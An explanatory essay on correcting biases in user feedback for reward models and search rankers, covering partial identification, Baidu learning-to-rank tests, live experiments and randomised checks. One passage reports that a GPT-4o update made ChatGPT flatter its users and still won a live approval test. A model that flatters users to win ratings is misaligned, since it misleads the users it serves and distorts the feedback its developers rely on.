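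One test of the approach used data on older Americans who had reported how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Both their later behaviour and the combined method implied a smaller effect. The gap between what people said and what they did seems to have mattered more here than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

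That conclusion depends on the key assumption, which fails if people with different tastes give the same socially acceptable answer. Users who enjoy flattery might well deny it in a survey, so the method could fail for one of the biases developers most want to correct.

### When ambiguity does no harm

An uncertain reward is a problem only if the possible rewards would lead to different decisions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the intended use.

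One harmless change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the task has ended, and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole sequence of steps, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so the best course of action stays the same. For a chatbot that answers each prompt once, the starting state is the prompt, so the change only adds the same constant to the reward of every response to that prompt. Bradley–Terry comparisons can't determine this constant. A developer doesn't need it to find the best response to each prompt, but does need it to compare rewards across prompts, for example to find which topics the assistant handles worst.

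The ambiguity in the log of copies is harmful, because it leaves open whether response A or response B satisfies more users.

Comparisons can be more informative when people make mistakes. If everyone always chose the better response, a developer could learn only the order of the rewards from their choices, and couldn't tell whether a response that is always decent is better than one that is excellent half the time and useless otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward between two responses is larger, so a developer can estimate the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that this depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

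Ambiguity that was harmless in training can become harmful in a new environment. Suppose half of a coding assistant's suggestions work, and we can learn from the data only that a suggestion is worth 5 to users on average. Users might value a working suggestion at 10 and a failed one at 0, or a working one at 4 and a failed one at 6. If the assistant moves to a setting where 90% of suggestions work, the average value is 9 in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

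Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average value, some reward fits the old data and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result covers any data that depend only on the expected future reward of each action, including demonstrations under the standard models. In principle, developers can avoid this problem by having people compare actual outcomes, because developers can use those comparisons to learn the value of each outcome separately.

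### Choosing under ambiguity

If the ambiguity does affect a decision, the developer needs a rule for choosing between options with uncertain values. Cui compares several rules from classical decision theory. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, and maximax picks the option with the highest possible value. Minimax regret picks the option that minimizes the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly.

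Suppose the developer can promote either code or chat and wants to promote whichever satisfies the larger share of its users. With no assumption about who rates, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Code | Chat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst case) | 40% | 6.4% | Code |
| Maximax (best case) | 90% | 96.4% | Chat |
| Minimax regret (largest loss) | 56.4 points | 83.6 points | Code |

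Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice here, but they often don't. Suppose the chat ratings are for a new version, and the developer knows that the old one satisfied 45% of users. Under maximin, the developer keeps the old version, because the new one might satisfy only 6.4%. Under minimax regret, the developer switches, because switching could lower satisfaction by up to 38.6 points, while keeping the old version could mean missing a gain of up to 51.4 points.

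Cui also considers rules that choose at random. In this example, giving the new version to a random 57% of users would reduce the largest possible loss to 22 points. A developer using maximin would still reject that plan, because its worst case is below 45%. Cui concludes that there is no single standard for the best decision under partial identification, so the developer has to decide which kind of mistake matters most.

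The choice of rule also affects what a developer should report. The interval for code minus chat, from −56.4 to 83.6 points, is enough to calculate the regrets, but maximin requires the separate intervals for code and chat.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

People often complain that worst-case intervals are too wide to be useful, and they are partly right. Learning that chat satisfies between 6.4% and 96.4% of its users adds little to what most people would already assume. The extremes are also implausible. The lower one requires that every user who didn't rate was dissatisfied, although 64% of those who did rate were satisfied. Decisions made by maximin or minimax regret can therefore depend on implausible cases.

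Manski argues that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. In his view, researchers should show what follows from weak assumptions before they add stronger ones. Skalse and colleagues cite him as a model for their own approach, which describes how ambiguous the reward remains under given assumptions. They contrast this with the usual practice in reward learning of adding assumptions until only one reward fits.

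The reply makes a convincing case for reporting the worst-case interval, which, unlike the usual error bars, shows how much the estimate depends on what the developer assumes about the 900 chat users who didn't rate. The reply is less helpful to a developer who has to act, because an interval that includes both a large gain and a large loss doesn't settle the decision.

Assumptions of intermediate strength are often more useful than either extreme. For example, code satisfies more users than chat if, for each kind of answer, the satisfaction rate among users who didn't rate is within 11 percentage points of the rate among those who did. Colleagues who know the product can debate whether that is plausible, and a survey of users who didn't rate could provide evidence.

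## Do unbiased estimators do better on real user data?

A correction with a proof of unbiasedness can still give worse results than no correction, because its model of user behaviour may be wrong or it may add more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. Researchers have tested corrections in three ways. In simulations, they generate the feedback, usually from the same behaviour model that the correction assumes. In offline tests, they train models on real feedback from a company's logs, then compare the results with expert judgements or with clicks they set aside. In live tests, they show competing systems to real users. Corrections usually help in simulations, and several teams have reported successful live tests. But in the largest public offline test, on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the standard corrections brought no consistent improvement.

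### Simulated clicks

Researchers simulate clicks using queries for which experts have already judged the documents. A ranker orders the documents, and a program clicks on them with probabilities that depend on the experts' judgements and an assumed behaviour model. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) traces this set-up to Joachims and colleagues, who applied IPS to the position-based model.

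In the original simulations, users examined rank 10 a tenth as often as rank 1, and about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant documents. A ranker trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained with IPS became nearly as accurate as a ranker trained on the experts' judgements. With little data, though, the uncorrected ranker did better, because the IPS weights increase variance.

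The team also gave IPS the wrong propensities. It still beat the uncorrected ranker when the assumed effect of position was too weak, but it could do harm when that effect was too strong. Suppose users examine rank 10 a tenth of the time. If a developer assumes they examine it a fifth of the time, each click there counts five times instead of ten, which corrects only part of the bias. If the developer assumes a thirtieth, each click counts thirty times, so a few accidental clicks can move a document far up the ranking.

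These experiments measure how much a correction helps if users behave roughly as the simulation assumes, but they provide no evidence about whether real users behave that way. The same is true of ImplicitRM's results, which came from simulated copies.

### The first test on Baidu's logs

In *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), Zou, Mao and colleagues released over 1.2 billion Baidu search sessions with real clicks, along with 7,008 test queries whose documents experts had graded from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). This made a more realistic test possible, because most earlier datasets had only simulated clicks, and the one with real clicks had expert grades for just 100 queries.

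The team scored rankers by discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results (DCG@10). This metric divides each document's gain, which depends on its grade, by log₂(rank + 1) and adds up the results. A document therefore counts fully at rank 1, half at rank 3 and 29% at rank 10. With the usual gain of 2^grade − 1, a good document (grade 2) has a gain of 3 and a perfect one (grade 4) has a gain of 15. Ten good documents would score 13.6.

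A language model trained on uncorrected clicks scored 6.17. Four standard corrections, including IPS, scored between 6.18 and 6.24. The uncorrected score had a standard deviation of 0.12 between training runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The dual learning algorithm (DLA), which estimates examination and relevance together and uses each to correct the other, scored highest. DLA beat the uncorrected model 9.15 to 8.81 on frequent queries, but not on rare ones, where the scores were 3.92 and 3.94.

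Zou and colleagues suggest that clicks on a good search engine may be less biased than the behaviour model assumes. In that case, the corrections would be too large, as they were in the simulations that overstated the effect of position.

However, the test had a more basic problem. Hager and colleagues found that putting the documents in random order scores about 6.69, which is higher than any of the trained models. The experts' grades explain this score, since the average graded document has a gain of about 1.47 and the discounts for the ten ranks add up to 4.54, so a random order should score about 6.7. If every model does worse than chance, small differences between them are weak evidence about which training method is better.

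Hager and colleagues identified other flaws. The IPS model used position effects from a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's own clicks. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box listing other people's searches. Most of the models learned from each document separately, although comparing the documents on a page often works better.

Entrants in a 2023 competition on unbiased learning to rank, which used the same data, had similar trouble. In *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) report that their click-trained language model stopped improving at a score of about 7, and that they began to suspect a bug in the organisers' code. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by how well their words match the query, reached 9.42 without any training on clicks. The team combined BM25 with other simple measures and finished second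 without having tried any of the standard corrections for biased clicks.

### The reanalysis

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, wrote new training code and estimated the position effects from Baidu's clicks. They trained small neural rankers on 1.8 million sessions, tuned each method's settings and tested the rankers on 6,985 of the expert-graded queries. The rankers' input was a language model's numerical summary of each query and document.

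A correction might have more effect if it could influence those summaries, so the team also trained six language models from scratch, each on 512 million examples. Some used a pointwise loss, which scores the prediction for each document separately, and others used a listwise loss, which compares the documents on a page. The table shows DCG@10, with the small rankers using summaries from the team's own language model.

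| Model and loss | Uncorrected | IPS | Two-tower | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ranker, pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.64 | – |
| Small ranker, listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 | – | 7.89 |
| Language model, pointwise | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 | – |
| Language model, listwise | 8.48 | 7.45 | – | 7.80 |

For the small rankers, no correction changed the score by much more than 0.1 in either direction. Switching from a pointwise to a listwise loss raised the score by 0.3. With a third loss, LambdaRank, the score was 8.23 without a correction and 8.22 with one. A few of the improvements from corrections were statistically significant, but so were some of the declines. Results were similarly mixed when the rankers used other inputs.

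Corrections had much larger effects on the language models, mostly for the worse. The two-tower method improved the pointwise model by 0.2, but IPS lowered the score by about a point with either loss, and the uncorrected listwise model scored highest. The team trained each of these models once, with standard settings, because training was expensive. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance or poor settings, although a drop of a whole point is harder to explain that way.

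Variance may explain part of the trouble with IPS. In this experiment, the IPS weight of a click becomes its training label, up to a limit of ten. If users examine a rank a fifth as often as rank 1, a click there gets a label of 5, and the pointwise loss becomes

−5 log r + 4 log(1 − r),

where r is the predicted relevance. This loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as r approaches 1. If the log showed the same document many times, the displays without clicks would balance this out. But the training data contain only about 1.2 displays for each combination of query and document, so a flexible model can fit individual clicks instead of averaging over them. Hager and colleagues did not test this explanation.

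A separate offline comparison also gave mixed results. *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task* (Niu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared ten models trained on about a million Baidu sessions. Scores are DCG@10 divided by the best possible value for each query, so a perfect ranking would score 1. The uncorrected listwise model scored 0.514, IPS with the position-based model 0.520 and DLA 0.522. IPS with a more complex click model scored only 0.488, significantly worse than no correction.

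These figures may understate how useful the corrections are. All ten models used features from a language model that another team had trained with a correction for biased clicks, so even the "uncorrected" models may have benefited indirectly from a correction.

### Better click predictions, but not better rankings

Corrections did help to predict clicks. Hager and colleagues measured the small pointwise rankers' average prediction loss on held-out clicks, and every correction reduced it. The two-tower model reduced it most, from 0.221 to 0.213 with the team's own summaries as input and from 0.247 to 0.228 with traditional measures such as word matching.

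This improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can predict clicks better without estimating relevance more accurately. An uncorrected model has no information about where a document appeared, and any model with that information can use it to predict clicks. Position would help even if users clicked the top results only because Baidu had placed more relevant documents there. Of the three click models that Niu and colleagues compared, the complex one that gave the worst IPS ranking was the best at predicting clicks.

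The most striking evidence that clicks and expert grades favor different rankings is that BM25 scored 9.54 in the reanalysis, higher than every model trained on clicks. Some of those models had the BM25 score as an input, so they could have matched BM25's result by ranking on that input alone. Training on clicks instead led them to rank documents in a way that agreed less with the expert grades.

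### Why did the corrections not help?

Hager and colleagues conclude that Baidu's users did have a position bias to correct, because four ways of estimating it gave similar results. Three compared clicks on the same document at different ranks, and the fourth compared documents with similar features. In all four estimates, the probability that a user examines a result falls steeply from the top of the page.

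That agreement also makes them doubt that the problem was a lack of identification, because the four methods would probably have reached different answers if the clicks had left the position effects undetermined. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an error that all four methods share. Hager and colleagues acknowledge that documents probably changed rank because Baidu's system used information missing from the dataset, not because of random swaps. If those changes followed relevance, all four methods would overestimate position bias, and the corrections would be too strong, as Zou and colleagues suspected.

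Users may also behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. For example, a picture may attract clicks, and a summary that answers the question may make a click unnecessary. Hager and colleagues think this might explain why listwise losses work so well. They doubt it explains the whole failure, because simple position corrections still helped in earlier simulations of more complex user behaviour.

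Some evidence suggests that a richer model would help. The team that won the 2023 competition reported better rankings after adding a result's height and media type to its correction. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) proposes another extension, which accounts for some queries being more likely than others to get any clicks. This could matter a great deal on Baidu, where more than half of the sessions in Hager and colleagues' sample had no clicks.

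Another explanation is that the test measured a different skill from the one the models learned. The logs contain mostly the ten documents that Baidu put on the first page, but the experts also graded documents that an early stage of the search engine had ranked as low as 990th. They judged 55% of the documents they graded to be bad. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. A position correction might help a ranker choose between two decent results without helping it recognise an irrelevant one. BM25's high score fits this explanation, because matching words is a good way to reject documents on the wrong topic.

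Baidu's existing ranking may have helped the uncorrected models. Documents at the top get more clicks, so a ranker trained on raw clicks partly learns to imitate the system that placed them there. If that system is good, imitating it helps, and a correction removes some of the benefit. Hager and colleagues observed that the best-scoring models tended to agree with Baidu's ranking, but the dataset lacks the information to test this explanation properly.

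Experts and users may also disagree about what makes a result good. Zou and colleagues admit that their 80-page guidelines for the experts cannot cover every case. The general rule puts up-to-date documents ahead of authoritative ones, but people with a medical question may care more about authority. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think that relevance alone misses much of what satisfies users, so their newer Baidu dataset, *FULTR*, combines relevance with authority, quality, recency, clicks and reading time. If experts and users disagree, a correction could recover users' preferences accurately and still not do better when judged by the experts' ratings.

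The mismatch between training and test documents seems the most convincing of these explanations, because it is a known feature of the dataset and would also account for BM25's success. But several of the others could also be true. To tell them apart, researchers would need clicks and expert grades for the same queries, as Hager and colleagues recommend.

### Tests against later clicks

An offline test can avoid disagreement with experts by judging rankers by users' clicks. Google engineers did this with two weeks of search logs from the company's email and file-storage services in April 2017, which held about four million queries per service each week. They trained rankers on the first week and measured how high each ranker placed the results that users clicked in the second week.

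A correction using position effects estimated from random swaps improved this score by 2.1% for email but only 0.15% for file storage. The engineers also tried RegressionEM, which learns the position effects from ordinary clicks. It raised the score by 1.95% for email and lowered it by 0.07% for file storage. RegressionEM was also among the methods that brought little or no benefit on Baidu's logs, so its value seems to depend heavily on the service.

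The second week's clicks also had position bias, so the engineers applied IPS weights to them. The random swaps make those weights more credible than weights from an ordinary log. But the score still relies on the position-based model, so it might not reveal a mistake in the assumptions that the model and the correction share.

### Live tests

In a live test, researchers can observe how users respond to the new ranking instead of guessing. Joachims and colleagues ran such a test on a search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities by randomly swapping the top result with one from the first 21 ranks for a week. They then trained one ranker with IPS and one without, both on about 7,200 clicks from a 21-day log.

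The experiment compared the rankers by merging their two lists of results for each query, so that neither ranker had a position advantage, and recording which ranker's results the user clicked more. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. If the two were equally good, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The corrected ranker also beat the site's hand-tuned ranker, with 87 wins, 48 losses and 83 ties.

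Several differences from the Baidu tests might explain this success. The propensities came from a randomised experiment, whereas documents on Baidu probably changed position for reasons related to their relevance. The scientific search engine had a simple hand-tuned ranker, so imitating it probably helped an uncorrected model less. And the site's own users decided which ranking was better. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

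Google has reported successful live tests on much larger services. *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search* (2016) describes online experiments on one of the world's largest personal search engines, where each user searches their own documents. Few people see the same document, so the researchers couldn't estimate its relevance from repeated clicks. Instead, they estimated a bias that varies with the type of query and found that correcting for it significantly improved search results.

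*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a position correction added to YouTube's system for recommending the next video. In this two-tower model, the main network predicts clicks, viewing time, likes and other reactions, and a small second network estimates the effect of position. The team trained both on ordinary logs without random swaps.

The team tested the system offline and with live users, and reported substantially better recommendations. The system also used a new way of learning to predict several reactions at once, so the correction was not responsible for all of the improvement.

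These live tests are good evidence that corrections can help real users, but they probably overstate how often that happens, because companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. A corrected ranker can also outperform an uncorrected one while remaining biased, because its propensities only need to be more accurate than the uncorrected ranker's implicit assumption that users examine every rank equally often.

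### Chat assistants

None of the experiments on debiased reward models in earlier sections compared how real users responded to assistants trained with corrected and uncorrected rewards. Han and colleagues ran live tests at Meta, but their reward model predicted hearts without correcting for who sent them or why. The increase in hearts therefore shows that the reward model influenced users' behaviour in the intended direction, but not how much more satisfied they were.

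OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users doesn't compare corrected ratings with uncorrected ones either. The company believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the user results were positive. In search, a live test can expose a bad position correction because users who see the new ranking can ignore results they don't want. But if users enjoy flattery, a flattering assistant can win a live test of user approval, and even a perfect correction for who gives ratings would not change the result.

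## Which tests and experiments can replace assumptions?

A live test shows how users respond to a finished system, but if the system performs worse than expected, the test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Developers can test some assumptions directly, with existing data or new experiments.

### Tests on existing data

Overlap is the easiest condition to check, by looking for kinds of answers with few or no ratings. Passing this check shows only that the log has enough ratings for each combination of features the developer thought to check. If the log doesn't record which users are medical experts, for example, it may contain plenty of ratings for plain answers about rare diseases but none from an expert, and the check would still pass.

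Developers can also test whether any set of rewards could explain users' choices. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B and of choosing B over C must add up to those of choosing A over C.

Xing turns this into a general test by proving that a set of rewards can fit the choices exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, however long. Suppose users prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time each, but A to C only 60% of the time. The log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are then 1, 1 and −0.4, which add up to 1.6, so no rewards fit all three comparisons.

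The votes from Chatbot Arena failed this test. Inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% by chance. After Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, the data covered 74 pairs of 32 language models. Linking 32 models takes 31 pairs, and each of the other 43 closes a cycle, so the data allow 43 independent checks. Xing estimated the chance level by simulating the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the simulations were as inconsistent as the real votes.

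A single score per model therefore doesn't fully explain the votes, but it comes close. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit, and chance accounts for more than half of that loss. The inconsistencies seemed largest for coding prompts, which would make sense if code takes more attention to judge, but there were too few votes to be sure.

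Many reward-model datasets don't allow this test. It requires users to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and a log with only two responses per prompt contains no cycles.

The test also misses any bias that acts like extra reward. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but B's familiar format adds 2 to its appeal. The log-odds are −1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and −2 for C over A, and they add up to zero. A Bradley–Terry model would fit these choices perfectly and give B the highest reward, although A is the best response.

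### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect but that a hidden confounder probably would. Suppose users can choose between an old and a new version of an assistant. Users who chose the new version give favourable ratings 70% of the time, compared with 62% for users who kept the old one. The developer looks up how the same two groups rated the old version in the month before the new one came out. If the figures were 68% and 60%, the eight-point gap already existed, so the new version probably didn't cause it. The users who switched may have been easier to please.

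*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) says that a good control must be unaffected by the intervention and must depend on the same hidden traits as the main outcome. The researchers use controls to check experiments in which language models simulate users. A model playing a 30-year-old man might act like a serious athlete with a health coach who uses technical terms, and like a less active man with a coach who uses general terms. The two coaches would then have different clients, even though the experimenter gave the model the same description each time. To detect this, the researchers ask the simulated user about traits that a conversation cannot change, such as race. In several major families of models, the answers shifted with the intervention.

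Lin and colleagues warn that a control only weakly related to the hidden traits will make the bias seem smaller than it is. In the example of the two versions, equal ratings in the earlier month would be evidence that neither group was generally easier to please, but they would not rule out that some users switched because they had just started a project that any assistant would handle well.

### The same answer, shown in two ways

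Another check is to keep the answer the same and vary something that shouldn't matter. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found such a case on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. From March 2026, when a model had already answered a prompt, the site randomly chose whether to generate a new answer or reuse a stored one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, while stored answers usually appeared in full in under a second.

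The same 265 texts received decisive votes in both forms, winning an average of 57% when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. This comparison was not fully random, but the random draw produced a similar penalty of about 26 percentage points among answers to the same prompt. The votes therefore did not depend on the text alone. The site also randomly assigned answers to the left or right of the screen, and when both were new, the left one won 50% of the time. This is good evidence against a general preference for one side.

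The cycle test could easily miss the effect of delivery. If a site reused one model's answers more often than other models', that model might lose a similar amount of appeal in every comparison and look worse without producing a cycle.

All these tests can refute a behaviour model but cannot establish one, because a rival model may fit the same data equally well. Molenberghs and colleagues proved this for missing ratings. Agreement between methods doesn't establish a model either. On Baidu's logs, four estimates of position bias agreed, but correcting for that bias did not consistently improve rankings.

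### Randomising what users see and whom to ask

When a developer decides at random what users see, the probabilities are known and hidden traits cannot influence them. Randomly swapping search results randomizes their positions and also creates the links between ranks that make relevance identifiable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses at random to a representative group of people. In the earlier rare-disease example, the technical answer would then win 40% of comparisons, the correct figure for the whole population, instead of 75%. People would still disagree, and some would have to judge answers to questions they would never ask, perhaps without the knowledge to do so well.

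Developers can also randomise requests for feedback. Suppose the assistant asks for ratings of 1,000 randomly chosen chat answers, and users rate 400 of them. The developer knows the probability of asking but not each user's probability of replying. Without further assumptions, the satisfaction rate could lie in a range 60 percentage points wide, compared with 90 when only a tenth of users gave ratings. The range is narrower because a larger share of users replied, and random selection ensures that it applies to all chat users.

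The wording of a feedback request may affect who replies. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes feedback forms that evaluators found unfriendly or "transactional". It warns that asking for "helpful feedback" may imply that other feedback is unwelcome. Randomly varying the wording would show whether it changes the replies, but not which version gets the most representative replies.

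Later processing of the data can also undo the benefits of randomisation. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) argues that common practices, including A/B tests, can introduce confounding when they lead a system to ignore features it has recorded. For example, a developer might train a new model on the pooled logs of two versions without recording which version each user saw. If one version showed difficult answers mainly to experts, the new model could wrongly generalise the experts' tastes to all users.

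### Correcting a large log with a few random ratings

Ratings of randomly chosen items are expensive to collect, so developers usually have few of them. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of these ratings to correct a much larger log of ordinary ratings. Earlier methods used random ratings to tune the propensity and outcome models. Li and colleagues prove that this can leave a bias if there is a hidden confounder, because even perfectly tuned models depend only on recorded features.

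Their method gives each ordinary rating an additional weight, chosen so that the recommender's average error on the ordinary ratings equals its average error on the random ones. Many sets of weights can do this, so the method is designed to find one in which the weights are fairly even. In the chat example, 64 of 100 ratings were favourable. If 40% of a random sample of users were satisfied, the developer could give each favourable rating a weight of 0.625 and each unfavourable one a weight of 1.67, so that the 64 favourable ratings would count as 40 and the 36 unfavourable ones as 60. In practice, a model predicts the weights from the user and the item, and training alternates between updating the weights and updating the recommender.

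The team tested the method on Yahoo song ratings and the Coat dataset. They used 2,700 random ratings to correct 311,704 ordinary ones for songs, and 232 to correct 6,960 for coats. They used the same number of other random ratings to choose settings and kept the remaining random ratings for testing. The table shows how well each method ranked the top five items, where 1 is a perfect ranking. AutoDebias is one of the earlier methods that use random ratings for tuning.

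| Method | Songs | Songs, with balancing | Coats | Coats, with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and random ratings pooled | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| IPS | 0.549 | 0.564 | 0.509 | 0.521 |
| Doubly robust | 0.550 | 0.569 | 0.521 | 0.523 |
| AutoDebias | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.522 | 0.544 |

Balancing improved every method on both datasets. But on the song dataset, AutoDebias without balancing did much better than the other methods did with balancing, so tuning with random ratings can matter more than balancing. A recommender trained only on the random ratings did worst because there were too few to learn from. Forcing the two average errors to match too closely reduced accuracy, perhaps because an average over a few random ratings is imprecise.

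Matching a single average does not show where the bias is. Suppose 60% of users in a random survey are satisfied overall, but the estimate from the code-and-chat log is 72%. Lowering the estimate for chat from 64% to 40% would make the averages match, but so would lowering the estimates for both chat and code by 12 points. To distinguish between these corrections, the developer needs enough random ratings for each kind of answer.

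Researchers have since combined the two sources in other ways. In *A Partial Initialization Strategy to Mitigate the Overfitting Problem in CATE Estimation* (2025), a model first learns general patterns from a large observational dataset and is then corrected with data from a small randomised trial. Such methods still need randomised data, and Xiao and colleagues point out that showing people random items can make a service worse for them. A chat assistant could reduce this harm by choosing at random between two answers that seem about equally good, but the resulting data would reveal little about answers that are never candidates.

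### Forcing failures to reveal a bias

An experiment can also reveal some biases that can't be detected from ordinary choices. Biechy and colleagues study a user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the more they trust an option. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly, regardless of its real quality. An unbiased user loses confidence in it and tries something else, while the biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it.

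In one simulation, users initially expected the option to succeed 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user would expect it to succeed 23% of the time, while a user who mistook every failure for a success would expect it to succeed 95% of the time. An observer could then tell the two types apart with about 95% accuracy. This version of the test required users to keep choosing the failing option. When they could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only 9.6 forced failures on average.

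The simulated bias was extreme, since at first the user would have recognised only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases were harder to detect, and in some simulations 600 rounds were not enough.

The test can fail completely if the bias is fixed. Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of all successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. This user recognises every forced failure, just as an unbiased user would, so the test cannot distinguish the two users. If the user sometimes mistakes failures for successes, as in the earlier coding example, forced failures can reveal a difference. Biechy and colleagues do not work out how many rounds that would take.

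Sixteen failures in a row would also frustrate users and might drive them away. Biechy and colleagues argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes, and should limit tests to low-stakes settings where users have consented and can verify evidence that contradicts their beliefs. For instance, a coding assistant could show a user a real test that their preferred solution fails. Fabricated failures also make the diagnosis unreliable. Users who still trust a good tool after the developer has sabotaged it are right about the tool, and users who give up may be annoyed rather than persuaded. Even with a correct diagnosis, the developer would still have to work out how to help.

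### Response times, gaze and reasons

Less intrusive measurements, such as how long people take to choose, can also add information. According to *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), recording these times takes almost no effort and can reduce the number of comparisons needed to learn people's preferences.

Researchers often interpret response times with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. Evidence accumulates faster when the reward gap is larger, and more cautious people have higher thresholds. Suppose two users both choose A over B 73% of the time, but the second takes four times as long. The model implies that the second user has a threshold twice as high and a reward gap half as large. A developer who saw only the choices would infer the same gap for both. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference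 Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model which adapts to new kinds of users from their choices alone cannot always learn their rewards, and that response times solve this problem if the drift-diffusion model is correct.

Xing examined 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A response time carried about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried almost none. Xing therefore suggests that response times could help distinguish pairs of responses with similar value from pairs whose important differences are hard to notice. That seems doubtful under the basic drift-diffusion model, because evidence accumulates slowly in both cases and the choices are equally slow and evenly split. People may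 also take longer because a response is long or something distracts them.

The same experiment recorded where people looked. Each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one step in actual quality. Looking longer may influence the choice, or people may look longer at the option they already favor. For a chat assistant, gaze data could at least show whether a user looked at both responses.

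Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons, but people may not know what influenced them. On compar:IA, the way a text was delivered changed the reasons visitors gave about its content. They were about 23 points less likely to call a text complete, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect, when the same text appeared at once.

Specific requests may be more reliable than general reasons or priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated responses from 21 language models. Their priorities did not predict how strongly their ratings favoured text features meant to measure those qualities. But people who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings.

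### What randomisation leaves assumed

People may still not vote. On compar:IA, 62.5% of the new answers that the site could have replaced with stored ones were in conversations that ended without a vote. Because delivery may have changed who voted, Chen and colleagues calculated that the penalty for stored answers was between 29 and 40 points. Even this range assumes that delivery did not make some people more likely to vote and others less likely.

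Users may also influence one another. Xiao and colleagues note that people rate items differently after reading public opinions. If half of an assistant's users receive a new version and praise it online, their praise may change how the other half rate the old one. The experiment would then wrongly estimate what would happen if everyone had the new version.

Finally, the recorded answer may not be the preference that matters. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models for a commercial service, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying questions before it. A reward model trained on these ratings therefore favoured long answers over useful questions. Randomly assigning clarifying questions would accurately measure their effect on thumbs-up ratings, but a developer relying on that measurement would still have the model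 ask too few.

Votes can miss drawbacks as well as benefits. On compar:IA, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, but slower answers did not do detectably better or worse in the votes. A vote compares two answers, so it cannot reflect a delay that affects both.
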